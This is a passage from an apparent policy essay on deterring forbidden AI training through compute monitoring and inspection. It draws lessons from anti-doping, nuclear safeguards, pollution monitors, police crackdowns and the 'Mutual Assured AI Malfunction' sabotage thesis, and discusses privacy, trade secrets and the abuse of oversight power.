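The survey may have overestimated doping, because athletes who misread the instructions or answered at random would distort the result. Andrea Petróczi and colleagues (2022) reported an estimate of roughly 10% to 20% of athletes from a different indirect method used at the same competitions. That is still far above the rate of positive tests at the World Championships. Comparing the survey with that rate also makes testing look weaker than it is, because the survey asked about a whole year, while a test can detect a drug only for days or weeks after use. If each test had a 2% chance of catching a doped athlete, ten tests a year would catch about 18% of them.

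Investigators have caught some athletes by means other than drug tests. The cyclist Lance Armstrong passed many tests during years of doping, and the US Anti-Doping Agency's 2012 case against him relied heavily on testimony from former team-mates.

There is some evidence that better detection reduces doping. The athlete biological passport records an athlete's blood values over several years, so testers can notice an unnatural change even if they never find a drug. Sergei Iljukov and colleagues (2018) found that leading Russian women distance runners became slower after athletics introduced the passport. Deterrence could explain this, but authorities were also banning many Russian runners in those years, which would have made the leading times slower even without deterrence.

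A government can defeat drug tests if it controls the laboratory. Richard McLaren, a lawyer who investigated Russian sport for the World Anti-Doping Agency, reported in 2016 that officials had swapped incriminating urine samples for clean ones during the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, passing the bottles through a hole in the laboratory wall at night. Much of the information came from the laboratory's former director, who had fled to the United States. A government that ran the monitoring equipment in its own AI data centres would have a similar opportunity to cheat.

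Stored samples can be retested when methods improve. Reanalysis of urine from the 2012 London Olympics with newer methods led to 73 findings of doping, most of which the original tests had missed. Inspectors could likewise keep snapshots of a model's weights and reanalyze them when better methods became available. But a developer could use a forbidden model for years before it was detected, whereas an athlete who loses a medal eight years later still loses part of what the doping gained.

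### Cameras and street crime

Surveillance cameras are the most familiar form of visible oversight. Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh, David Farrington and Amanda Thomas (2019) combined 76 evaluations of cameras in public places, published over four decades. Each evaluation measured crime before and after the cameras arrived, and compared the change with that in a similar area without cameras. Crime fell by 13% in the areas with cameras relative to the others, but the result varied with the type of crime and the place:

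| Crime or place | Effect of cameras |
|---|---|
| Drug crime | 20% reduction |
| Vehicle crime | 14% reduction |
| Property crime | 14% reduction |
| Violent crime | No significant effect |
| Disorder | No significant effect |
| Car parks | 37% reduction |
| Residential areas | 12% reduction |
| City centres, public housing and public transport | No significant effect |

One plausible explanation is that thieves and drug dealers choose where to work, while people who start fights are often angry or drunk and don't think about cameras. Training an AI model takes months of planning, which makes it more like theft. But a developer who badly wants a particular system gives up much more by holding back than a car thief does by avoiding a camera, since the thief can wait for another day or look for another car.

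Cameras worked better when somebody was ready to respond. Schemes in which staff watched the footage live reduced crime, while schemes that only recorded it showed no significant effect. The reduction was largest, at 34%, where authorities combined cameras with several other measures, such as better lighting and more guards, so part of it must be due to those measures.

Cameras can help solve crimes without measurably preventing them. Matthew Ashby (2017) studied about 250,000 crimes on British railways and found that recordings were useful in 65% of the cases where police had them. But the review found no significant reduction in crime on public transport.

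### Nuclear safeguards

States have tried to deter each other from making nuclear weapons through monitoring much like that proposed for AI. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most states promise not to build such weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. Under the agency's model agreement, the inspections aim for timely detection of any diversion to weapons and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

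The agency defines "early" by how long a state would need to turn the material into a bomb. Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium could be ready in weeks, so inspectors aim to detect a missing bomb's worth (8 kilograms of plutonium, for example) within about a month. The traditional goal is three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. Each interval is meant to give other states time to react. By this standard, Shavit's goal of finding a forbidden training run within 30 days after it ends would be too late.

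Iraq showed that a state could evade nuclear inspectors without taking any of the material they were checking. During the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre and found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing ways to enrich uranium at undeclared sites and in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. Routine inspections could confirm that Iraq still had the material it had declared, but they gave inspectors almost no way to look for an undeclared programme.

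Safeguards may still have influenced how Iraq pursued a bomb. For years it left the declared reactor fuel alone and worked on slow, expensive enrichment methods instead. This displacement delayed Iraq's progress. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and expected a war, it began a crash programme to extract uranium for a bomb from the safeguarded fuel, hoping to finish before inspectors could respond. The bombing in January 1991 interrupted the work. The threat of detection apparently no longer deterred Iraq once it was already facing sanctions and an invasion.

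After the war, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and they uncovered the secret programme from captured documents, buildings and equipment. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that more than 140 states now apply. It requires them to declare much more, including nuclear research, uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit places beyond those with declared nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium and plutonium. A registry that covered only declared AI chips would miss undeclared ones, just as the inspections before the war missed Iraq's secret programme, and the smuggling of Nvidia chips shows that undeclared chips would exist.

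The new methods worked in North Korea. In 1992 the country told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but samples from its laboratory indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites, agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for energy aid, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, fourteen years after inspectors had detected the violation.

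### States that never meant to cheat

Nearly all the states that promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons have kept that promise, but this does not show that inspections deterred them. States choose whether to join the treaty, and those that want nuclear weapons have the most reason to stay out. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

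A treaty can have a high compliance rate even if its inspections deter few states. Suppose that 90 states have no interest in a weapon and ten are tempted to acquire it. All 90 join a treaty with inspections, eight of the tempted states refuse, and one of the two that do join cheats. Of the treaty's 92 members, 91 (99%) comply, but the inspections can have deterred at most one of them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) argued more broadly that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little that they would not have done anyway.

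Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing states that were about equally likely to join. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) did so and found that treaty members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is evidence that the treaty matters, but it does not separate the effect of inspections from the effect of the treaty's other benefits, such as access to civilian nuclear technology and confidence that neighbours have made the same promise.

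An AI monitoring scheme that relied on volunteers would have the same problem. The first companies and governments to join would probably be those with nothing to hide, so their clean record would be little evidence of deterrence. But self-selection can help an overseer decide where to look. In the example, every state that refuses inspections is one of the tempted ones. This works best if joining is so small a burden that no innocent party has a reason to stay out.

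### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped write it and joined, then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

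In 1979, other governments had a strong clue that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at a nearby military laboratory and asked for an explanation, but it had no right to visit. The convention allows a member to complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. An American-led team could not investigate there until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Matthew Meselson and colleagues (1994) showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone directly downwind of the laboratory on one day in April 1979.

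Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. The same year, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had continued in breach of the convention. Alibek later said that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too, until he toured their former facilities. The lack of inspections therefore let one side cheat and left people on that side convinced that they were only keeping up with the other.

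Inspections might not have deterred the Soviet Union. A factory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and the convention permits research for defence. The United States used this argument in 2001 when it rejected a draft agreement on inspections, saying they would expose commercial secrets without catching cheats. AI training presents a similar difficulty, although a large training run is easier to notice than a fermenter that a laboratory can clean within hours.

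### What happens after detection?

The American strategist Fred Iklé described the problem seen in North Korea and Sverdlovsk long before either case arose. In his 1961 article *After Detection – What?*, he complained that negotiators were putting great effort into detecting violations of arms-control treaties and very little into deciding how to respond. He argued that detection alone does not deter a government that expects no painful response.

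Iklé thought democracies would often fail to respond to a violation. The evidence may be ambiguous, and the violator can dispute it or accuse the inspectors of spying. Leaders who signed the treaty may not want to admit that it has failed. Voters may oppose a costly rearmament or a war over something that has not yet harmed anyone. His example was Germany, which broke the disarmament terms of the Versailles treaty in the 1920s and 1930s. Britain and France knew enough about the breaches to act but did not stop them.

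Between states, the chance of punishment also depends on whether inspectors can convince other governments. Suppose inspectors detect 90% of forbidden training runs, convince other governments in half of those cases, and effective sanctions follow in half of the cases where they succeed. The violator then faces a 22.5% chance of punishment, which is barely enough to deter the firm with a 20% threshold and far too low for a state with a threshold of 43% or 75%. For American banks, by contrast, punishment became more likely in 1985. Detection had previously led to almost no consequences, but after that it clearly led to fines.

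Some military analysts believe that exposure can deter without a specific punishment. Thomas Mahnken, Travis Sharp and Grace Kim (2020) proposed that the United States and its allies keep many unarmed drones over the western Pacific and eastern Europe and share what they record. They call this "deterrence by detection" and argue that a state is less likely to attempt a quick seizure of territory if it knows it is constantly watched and its actions can be publicised. Such an operation is attractive partly because it offers surprise and deniability, so surveillance reduces the gain as well as raising the chance of a response.

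Monitoring did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine in February 2022. For months beforehand, the United States published intelligence about the Russian build-up, and commercial satellites photographed it. This publicity probably helped Ukraine's allies prepare and undermined some of Russia's pretexts for invading, but it did not prevent the war because Russia's plan no longer depended on secrecy. Exposure would also fail to deter a government that had decided to build a forbidden AI system openly.

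### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) answers Iklé's question about what follows detection by arguing that rivals will sabotage the project. The paper concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. It argues that a state close to building such a system threatens its rivals because it could use the system to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The paper concludes that rivals will disable the project before it is finished, and that no state will try to build one because each expects this.

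The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Sabotage could escalate through several stages:

1. Intelligence agencies spy on the developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training, for instance by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
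3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Armed forces strike the data centre or its power station.
5. The conflict widens to many data centres or to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Much of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is denial, but it becomes deterrence when a government expects its AI project to be sabotaged and so does not start it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider MAIM already the default between AI superpowers, because data centres are vulnerable and spying on AI companies is relatively easy. They reject a voluntary halt because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and they argue that states will break even a treaty unless it is backed by force.

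The state in the earlier example would gain 100 from a forbidden system and lose 200 by falling behind. If sabotage would also destroy an investment worth 100, it must have more than a 75% chance of success to deter the state when it expects its rival to go ahead regardless. If the state trusts that its own threats will restrain the rival, the threshold drops to 50%. The attacker has to notice the project, decide to act and succeed, so a 90% chance at each step gives 73% overall, and an 80% chance gives 51%. At these rates the threat works only if it is mutual, and even then 80% at each step is barely enough.

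Past sabotage has mostly delayed programmes. Barnett and Scher list the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear project, American and Israeli cyber operations against Iran, and American cyber operations against North Korea. Iran kept enriching uranium after the computer worm Stuxnet wrecked many of its centrifuges, and North Korea built its bomb. These cases are not a full test of MAIM, because the targets had little ability to sabotage the attackers in return and the attackers had not announced what they would do.

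### Can rivals see enough?

Barnett and Scher argue that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see the other's projects and has the means to disable them. States can find large data centres, but it is much harder to tell whether a particular one is training a dangerous system. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so closely intertwined that verification would require deep access to a state's military and economic secrets.

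A state that misses a rival's project can't stop it, and one that wrongly believes a project exists may attack without cause. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's progress, even when those beliefs are wrong. False alarms also weaken the incentive to hold back. If a state that complied still faced a 20% chance of sabotage to its ordinary data centres, the 50% threshold in the example would rise to 60%.

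Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They think a single unknown flaw in a phone or in workplace messaging software would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also expect the threat of sabotage to encourage states to accept inspections, because a government that can show its data centre only serves consumers is less likely to have it sabotaged. Eventually, an AI system might inspect a developer's code on site and report only whether the site is building something forbidden, so that no human inspector would see the developer's secrets, though they call this idea speculative. Their argument about espionage is strongest for today's companies, but a government that moved its project onto isolated military networks would be harder to watch.

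### Would sabotage stay limited?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that threats of sabotage could lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues treat armed strikes as a last resort, but better security and AI-assisted surveillance might make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective. Missiles would then be states' only credible threat, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* considers dangerously unstable.

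To reduce the risk of escalation, the proposal would have governments tell each other in advance which actions would bring which response, develop more ways to disable a project by hacking, and build large data centres far from cities. Governments could also agree not to fortify the data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in a 1972 treaty so that each remained vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that fortification would work. An enormous underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage it during construction or threaten other assets.

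Several of these measures need the rivals to cooperate, although part of MAIM's appeal is that it is supposed to work without lengthy negotiations. The 1972 treaty is also a mixed precedent, since it lasted three decades but ended when the United States withdrew in 2002.

Secrecy also makes sabotage a weaker deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues see the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage, because a saboteur can pass off an attack as an ordinary fault and avoid a diplomatic crisis. But developers who blame a failed run on a bug will try again, because they have learned nothing about the risk of sabotage. The attack has denied them one model without deterring the next attempt. An attacker that reveals itself gains deterrence but risks retaliation. Mueller points out that secrecy also protects saboteurs, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish attacks whose source it can't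 identify.

Attacks can also destroy the monitoring that later deterrence depends on. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq moved to a secret and more determined weapons programme, according to the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011). In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites a day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the United States soon joined in. The strikes set back Iran's ability to produce highly enriched uranium, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of the roughly 440 kilograms it already had.

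James Fearon, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because the rival has many ways to hide and protect its weapons. A government that trusted its nuclear deterrent would have less to fear from falling behind in AI, and so less reason to race or attack. Fearon worries more that AI could help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

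MAIM is not meant to deter those groups. Hendrycks and colleagues write that mutual sabotage constrains the intentions of major powers, whereas terrorists are too unpredictable to deter. For terrorists, they rely on denial instead, which means tracking chips, preventing smuggling and protecting model weights from theft.

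## How much should developers know about how they are watched?

To deter developers, an overseer has to tell them something about its monitoring, but the more they know, the better they can work out what it misses. Chip smugglers who had notice of an inspection prepared for it. Traffic police face the same choice when they decide whether to announce where they will check drivers' speed.

### When to announce inspections

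Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses speeding to study whether teachers should announce what an exam will cover. If they do, students may neglect everything else, just as drivers who know where the police are may speed on other roads. Secrecy works better when the risk of being caught is high enough to deter people everywhere, but when the risk is too low for that, announcing where the checks will be at least deters people there.

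Suppose an overseer can inspect 10 of 100 data centres in a year. Each belongs to a firm that breaks the rules unless its chance of punishment is above 20%, and every inspection of a violator leads to punishment. If the overseer keeps its choice of sites secret, each firm faces a 10% risk and all of them violate. If it names the ten sites, those ten firms comply. It does better still by announcing that it will pick ten sites at random from a named group of 49, because each firm in the group then faces a risk of just over 20%. With 21 inspections, however, a secret choice among all the sites deters everybody:

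| Policy | Violations with 10 inspections | Violations with 21 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Secret choice among all 100 sites | 100 | 0 |
| Inspected sites named in advance | 90 | 79 |
| Secret choice within a named group of 49 | 51 | 51 |

Lazear also concludes that incentives should be concentrated on those who find it hardest to comply. A random inspection rate of 21% would not deter an actor with a 91% threshold, but inspectors permanently stationed at its site might.

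Police use the named-group policy when they announce a crackdown on one road or neighbourhood. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, imagine 100 citizens, half of whom never offend and half of whom offend unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, all 50 tempted citizens offend. If they announce that they will check everybody with brown eyes, and half the population has brown eyes, only the 25 tempted citizens with blue eyes offend. Eye colour is unrelated to crime in this example, and crime falls because the police check one group heavily enough to deter it. The paper also shows that police never need more than two groups, however much people differ in their temptation to offend.

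Crackdowns work only if offenders cannot easily leave the targeted group. If the overseer targeted data centres, an AI developer could move a training run to one outside the group, so the overseer would have to target companies instead. Companies outside the group would then know they were safe from the crackdown that year. Reducing violations from 100 to 51 is a real gain in traffic policing, but not where a single violation could cause a catastrophe. Crackdowns therefore suit frequent lapses, such as inaccurate compute reports, better than forbidden training runs.

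Some criminologists value crackdowns as a bluff that makes offenders overestimate their risk of being caught after the crackdown ends. Lawrence Sherman, cited by Eeckhout and colleagues, recommended in 1990 that police publicise their crackdowns and then secretly scale them back, but warned that the bluff would stop working if overused. In AI it would probably stop working quickly, because there are few frontier developers and they know how often inspectors visit them.

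### The air monitors that ran one day in six

American air-quality rules are a test of what happens when everybody knows the inspection schedule. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measures particle pollution at more than 1,200 sites and can penalise areas that exceed its limits. To save money, it lets many sites take measurements only every sixth day, which costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily measurements. The EPA publishes the measurement dates before the year begins.

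Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure air quality on the other five days at 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so a regular difference between monitored and unmonitored days would almost certainly be a response to the monitoring schedule.

Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. This average includes many places with no reason to manipulate their results. The gap was over 7% where the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero where the air had recently been clean. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap around sites that measured every sixth day disappeared after the sites closed.

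When a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days it used to run and hardly changed on other days, so the monitors had made the air cleaner only while they were running. Local governments may have helped cause this, since they were about 10% more likely on monitored days to issue pollution warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy.

Zou found no significant gap at sites that measured every third day, so more frequent monitoring may solve much of the problem. Random dates might also work but would be hard to organise, because technicians have to collect the filters and analyse them in a laboratory. If the EPA drew the dates at the start of the year, local officials might pass them on to polluters.

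Officials can also switch a monitor off when they expect bad results. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found signs of this in clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Zou told Resources, an environmental policy magazine, how the EPA discourages gaps in the data from its Acid Rain Program for power plants. If a plant's data are too incomplete, the agency fills each gap with the highest recent reading. An AI overseer could similarly announce in advance that it will assume any chip that stops reporting was training at full speed.

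### Experiments with unpredictable inspections

Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan set up drunk-driving checkpoints in two ways. In some areas they always used the road where they expected to catch the most drunk drivers, and in others they rotated among three roads. Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, found that rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. Drivers apparently learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. The rotating ones continued to reduce accidents for 90 days after the campaign ended, perhaps because drivers found it harder to tell that the police had stopped.

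An experiment in Chile, which bans the sale of Pacific hake, an endangered fish, every September, had a similar result. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, sent researchers posing as shoppers to markets with different inspection schedules. With unpredictable inspections, shoppers were 19 percentage points less likely to be able to buy hake. Inspections on a fixed timetable reduced the likelihood by 6 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Frequent inspections seemed less effective than occasional ones, possibly because vendors learned the inspectors' habits faster, but this difference could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, an AI overseer should vary what its inspectors check as well as when they come.

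An overseer can announce a campaign of inspections and still keep their dates unpredictable. In simulations based on the Rajasthan data, announcing the start of the campaign had only a moderate effect because drivers had little experience of such campaigns. When the simulated drivers had that experience, the announcement alone was enough to stop drunk driving. An AI overseer's first announcement might therefore achieve less than later ones, made once it had a record of carrying out inspections.

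### A model of secret and disclosed audits

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares secret and disclosed audits of AI companies, though it deals with privacy rather than malicious development. European law lets people demand that a company delete their personal data, and the company may also have to remove the influence of those data from models it has already trained. Thorough removal makes a model less accurate, so the company is tempted to remove only some of that influence. In the paper's scenario, an auditor tests the model, and a single failed test leads to a fine and an order to complete the removal.

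Each test can miss a violation, so the auditor has to decide how many to run. When audits are secret, the company cannot respond to the number of tests, so the auditor weighs the expected fines against the cost of testing. When audits are disclosed, the auditor announces the number first, and the company takes it into account when deciding how thoroughly to remove the data. Lin and colleagues prove that disclosed audits are more cost-effective. The advantage comes from the auditor committing to a number in advance, as in inspection games.

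The proof generously assumes that the auditor knows how much accuracy the company loses by removing data, that the auditor's tests are independent and as accurate as theory allows, and that an outside authority has fixed the fine. In simulations, disclosed audits increased the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% over an existing method. This payoff combines compliance with income from fines and the cost of testing, so compliance did not necessarily improve by that much.

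The auditor in the model also knows that the AI system exists and has access to it. An overseer looking for a secret training run would have neither that knowledge nor that access, so the result is most relevant to established companies. The result also supports disclosing only how intensive the audits are, because the company in the model never learns in advance which tests will catch it.

### What to publish and what to withhold

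An overseer should make public that it monitors developers, how often it inspects them on average, and what the consequences of a violation are. These facts help a developer estimate its risk but do not reveal a safe time or place to break the rules. The overseer should keep the dates and sites of inspections secret until the inspectors arrive.

Publishing the average inspection rate is a good idea only if the rate is high enough to deter violations. Otherwise, firms that had overestimated their risk might start to break the rules once they learned the true rate. A weak overseer therefore has an incentive to be vague, but increasing inspections would be safer than relying on developers' ignorance.

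Public compute thresholds do not fit this rule well. Developers know from the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations exactly how large a training run can be before the extra duties apply, much as counties knew from the EPA's calendar when the monitors would run. A legislature cannot keep the threshold secret, because developers have to know what the law requires of them. But an overseer with the legal authority could also check some runs below it.

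For example, the overseer could check every declared run above 10^25 operations and a random sample of those between 10^24 and 10^25, and publish both rates. If it checked ten of 200 smaller runs a year, each would have a 5% chance of being checked. This would deter a firm only if its loss from punishment were more than 19 times its gain from breaking the rules. A 5% chance might be enough to deter a firm from skipping some paperwork, but not from training a valuable forbidden model.

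An overseer could also look for a version of Zou's pollution gap by comparing the number of training runs just below the threshold with the number just above it. A cluster just below the threshold would suggest that developers were adjusting to it. Some might be lawfully avoiding extra duties, while others might be understating their compute. Comparing their reports with cloud bills would help distinguish the two.

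### Effects on lawful research

People may also avoid lawful activities if they know somebody is watching. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, all legal to read, fell abruptly by roughly 20% to 30% after the revelations. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries over the same period, and found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

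These studies do not establish how large the effect was. Page views and search totals do not show why people stopped reading or searching, and other news affected interest in the same subjects. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the revelations. Internet users also did not know clearly what would make them look suspicious, whereas an AI developer could read a published rule. Confusion about the limits of monitoring may therefore discourage more lawful work than monitoring itself does.

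Safety researchers could be particularly exposed to false suspicion, because their work may resemble malicious development from outside. They sometimes train a model to deceive its users to study how to detect deception, or test whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. An overseer could let researchers register these projects in advance and promise that registration will not itself trigger an investigation. Registered projects would still need occasional checks, since a malicious developer could also claim to be doing safety research.

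Small developers have less money to spend on compliance. If the paperwork for a training run costs $50,000, it adds about 0.04% to the $140 million chip bill for a run of 10^26 operations, but 3.6% to the $1.4 million bill for a run of 10^24. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of compute governance altogether. This would protect students and start-ups, but it conflicts with random checks below the threshold. One compromise would be to base those checks on records that cloud companies already keep, so most small developers would have no forms to fill in.

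### Trade secrets

Inspectors may learn how a developer trains its models, which data it uses and when it plans to release a product. Those inspectors might later work for a competitor, or lose the information to hackers. Rivals could even learn from a published inspection report how many chips a company is using.

The trusted computer in Shavit's scheme addresses part of this problem, because inspectors would not need to take the developer's code away. Chip telemetry reveals even less, because it doesn't include code or data. An overseer could also leave sensitive records with the developer, restrict which jobs its inspectors may take afterwards, and publish inspection rates for the industry instead of for each company. But inspectors learn the least about a model's purpose from the methods that best protect secrets.

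### Cloud companies and the US Constitution

American law may limit what cloud companies can collect for the government. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, considers constitutional objections, including the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches by the government. A court might treat a cloud company as the government's agent if the company had no reason of its own to search its customers' data. Customers would have a stronger claim to privacy if they had encrypted the data. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer encryption and "confidential computing", which is designed to keep data hidden from the cloud company even while its chips process it.

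The other objection rests on the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people speak. Lu argues that writing code can be a form of expression, so forcing a cloud company to build a decryption tool would probably be unconstitutional. Requiring the company to report routine figures would probably be allowed.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to report certain large training runs by foreign customers, along with the customer's name, address and means of payment. The rule would have applied only to models with capabilities that could help with malicious cyber activity, but it didn't explain how to determine which models had them. Lu warns that complying could involve looking at customers' models or training data.

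As a safeguard, Lu proposes requiring only objective measurements, such as the amount of processing power and the length of the run. These reveal little about a run's purpose, so the law would most restrict monitoring of purpose, where monitoring is already weakest. Investigators with other grounds for suspicion could ask a court for a warrant to examine the data directly. Lu's conclusions are legal arguments, and a court considering an actual monitoring law might disagree.

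### Concentration of power

An agency that monitors all large AI projects could abuse its position. It might inspect the government's critics more often than its friends, or pass one company's plans to another. Cloud companies acting as monitors also have a conflict of interest, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models and rent chips to competitors. They already see how much computing these customers use, but a reporting duty could give them a reason to collect more information about them.

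Such abuse is harder to notice when an agency keeps its choice of sites secret, because it can claim that any inspection was random. A verifiable lottery would help. The agency could choose a secret number and publish a digital fingerprint of it, so that the agency could not change the number later. It would then combine the number with the result of a public lottery to select the sites. Developers could not predict the selection, and when the agency revealed its number at the end of the year, anybody could check that it had followed the procedure.

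Inspections based on suspicion may be more productive than random ones, but a lottery can't govern them. The agency could instead record its reasons before each of these visits and let an independent body review them. Legislators could also forbid the use of monitoring data for other purposes, give developers a right of appeal, and make the agency's powers expire unless the legislature votes to renew them.

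### Suspicion of back doors

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American proposals to require location tracking in exported chips. The regulator was concerned about back doors, hidden features that would let outsiders obtain data from a chip or control it. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or remote off switches. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia products, although they also had an economic reason to promote domestic chips.

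In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers they thought might be diverted to China. Secret trackers can help investigators catch smugglers, but once discovered, they make it harder to convince foreign buyers that a chip has no other hidden features.

Better tracking could reduce the overall chance of detection if it leads buyers to switch to unmonitored chips. Suppose location checks raise the chance of detecting a diverted chip from 25% to 60%, while chips outside the system are never detected. The checks would still improve detection overall if fewer than 58% of buyers switched. That threshold is too optimistic if the buyers who switch are mainly those planning a violation, although they would lose access to Nvidia's chips, which may slow them down.

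Chip makers could reduce suspicion by designing a tracking feature that reports a chip's location but cannot read its data or switch it off, and by letting independent engineers examine the feature. Those engineers could also examine Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. This would address the fear of sabotage, but a foreign government might still object to the United States knowing where its chips are. It might object less if it could check American data centres in return, as Russia could check American missiles.
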